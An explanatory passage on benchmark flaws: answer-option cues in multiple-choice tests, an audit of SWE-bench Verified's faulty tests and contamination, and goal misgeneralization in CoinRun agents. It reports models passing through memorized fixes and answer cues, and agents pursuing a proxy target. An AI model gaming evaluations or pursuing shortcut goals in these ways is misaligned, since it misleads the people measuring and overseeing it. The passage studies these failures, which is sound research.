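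Editing the options can show which kind of strategy a model used. In one question, the options for what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

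Prompting can miss cues that training would find. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) fine-tuned a model on answer options alone. The model reached 87% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and 93% on GoldenSwag, where prompting without the question had given lower accuracy. On MMMU Pro, where each question has an image and ten options, it reached 51% without the image or the question. As with any cue-only baseline, a high score does not show that a model uses the cues when it can see the question.

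Accuracy on full multiple-choice questions doesn't show whether a model uses cues in the options. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, reports that models do much better on questions they can also answer from the options alone. That could mean that the cues help, or that those questions are easy. On the questions the toolkit flagged as containing real shortcuts, accuracy was slightly lower than on the others.

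### SWE-bench Verified

Contamination and wrong labels can occur in the same benchmark and bias its score in opposite directions. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, is an example. It has 500 problems from open-source projects. A model receives the description of a bug or missing feature, along with the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. The change passes if it satisfies tests that the model can't see.

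OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, which by the published percentages is 82 problems:

| Result of the audit | Problems | Share of the 138 | Share of all 500 |
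|---|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Tests too wide | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other flaws | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| All flawed problems | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

A narrow test requires details that a correct solution doesn't need. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. A wide test checks for more than the description specifies. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two other bugs that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

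The engineers reviewed only problems on which o3 had trouble, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. At least 16.4% of the 500 problems are flawed, and the 362 they did not review may also have flaws, such as tests that accept wrong solutions.

A test that rejects a correct solution is a wrong label, and it lowers a capable model's score. If all 82 flawed problems were impossible to pass, a model that wrote a correct fix for every problem would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so there was little room left to measure progress.

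Contamination has the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that this parameter had appeared in version 4.1 of the software. The model could have learned this from public release notes without seeing the benchmark, but it still had an advantage over an equally skilled programmer who didn't know it.

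OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the benchmark, in conversations of up to 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text. Gemini 3 Flash did so given only the problem's identifier. GPT-5 knew the correct fixes and could have revealed them, so a second model checked the strongest cases for such leaks. OpenAI published examples but no rate for each model, so the size of the effect on scores is unknown.

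Suppose a model can write correct fixes for 70% of the problems. If it fails all 82 flawed ones and passes 70% of the other 418, it scores 58.5%. If it also knows enough to pass 31 of the flawed problems, its score rises to 64.7%. If it recalls the fixes for another 30 problems that it could not otherwise solve, its score rises to 70.7%. This is very close to its real ability because the two errors cancel, so neither can be detected from the score.

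Correcting only one of the errors can therefore make a score less accurate. Repairing the tests would raise the scores of all capable models but leave contaminated ones with an advantage on problems they had seen. Using new problems with equally narrow tests would prevent recall but leave scores too low. The flawed tests also make recall more useful, because when tests require a name that the problem doesn't state, a model is most likely to pass if it has already seen the name. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, labels it "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

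### Agents trained by reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions in an environment, such as a game, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Agents can overfit or learn shortcuts too, and a simple video game called CoinRun has been the standard example of both. The agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers can produce as many as they like.

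Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built the game to measure overfitting. They trained agents on different numbers of levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. With the better of two network designs, the agents solved these percentages of levels:

| Training levels | Solved in training | Solved when new |
|---|---|---|
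| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 |

The agent trained on 100 levels learned to play them but failed to reach the coin on a third of new levels. Training on more levels from the same source closed this gap. With 500 training levels, weight penalties, dropout and data augmentation also narrowed it, as they do for overfitted classifiers.

The coin was at the far right in all these levels. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels, many more than it had taken to close the gap, and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. They had kept the skill but were pursuing the wrong target, which the researchers call goal misgeneralization. Running to the right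 had earned the same reward in training as getting the coin, so it is a shortcut in the same sense as the position of the stars and moons.

To tell overfitting from shortcut learning, Langosco and colleagues counted the levels in which an agent died or got stuck separately from those in which it reached the end without the coin. An overfitted agent mostly dies or gets stuck, while an agent with a shortcut mostly reaches the end without the coin. They also proposed a formal test that compares how probable an agent's path is if it was heading for some goal with how probable it is if it was following fixed reactions to its surroundings. In a small grid world, the test gave a 99.99% probability of a goal to paths that led to the goal's former location, and 7% to paths that wandered at random because the starting point had moved. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, and they say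 the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure caused by the shortcut. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to get coins placed anywhere. On Waterbirds, by contrast, exceptions to the shortcut in 5% of the training images were not enough, so the share needed varies by task.

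A retest in *CoinRun* (2023) shows why success on the shifted test needs a baseline. A standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but an agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50% by running into it on the way to the end. The standard agent's score is therefore weak evidence that it partly understood the task. *CoinRun* notes that the 3.63-point difference could come from the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

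Moving the coin shows that the agent has the wrong target, but that target could be either the right-hand side or the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases in which an agent reached it, the agent kept going right. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them. The two parts of the agent had learned different shortcuts, and neither had caused a failure in any test with the coin at the end.
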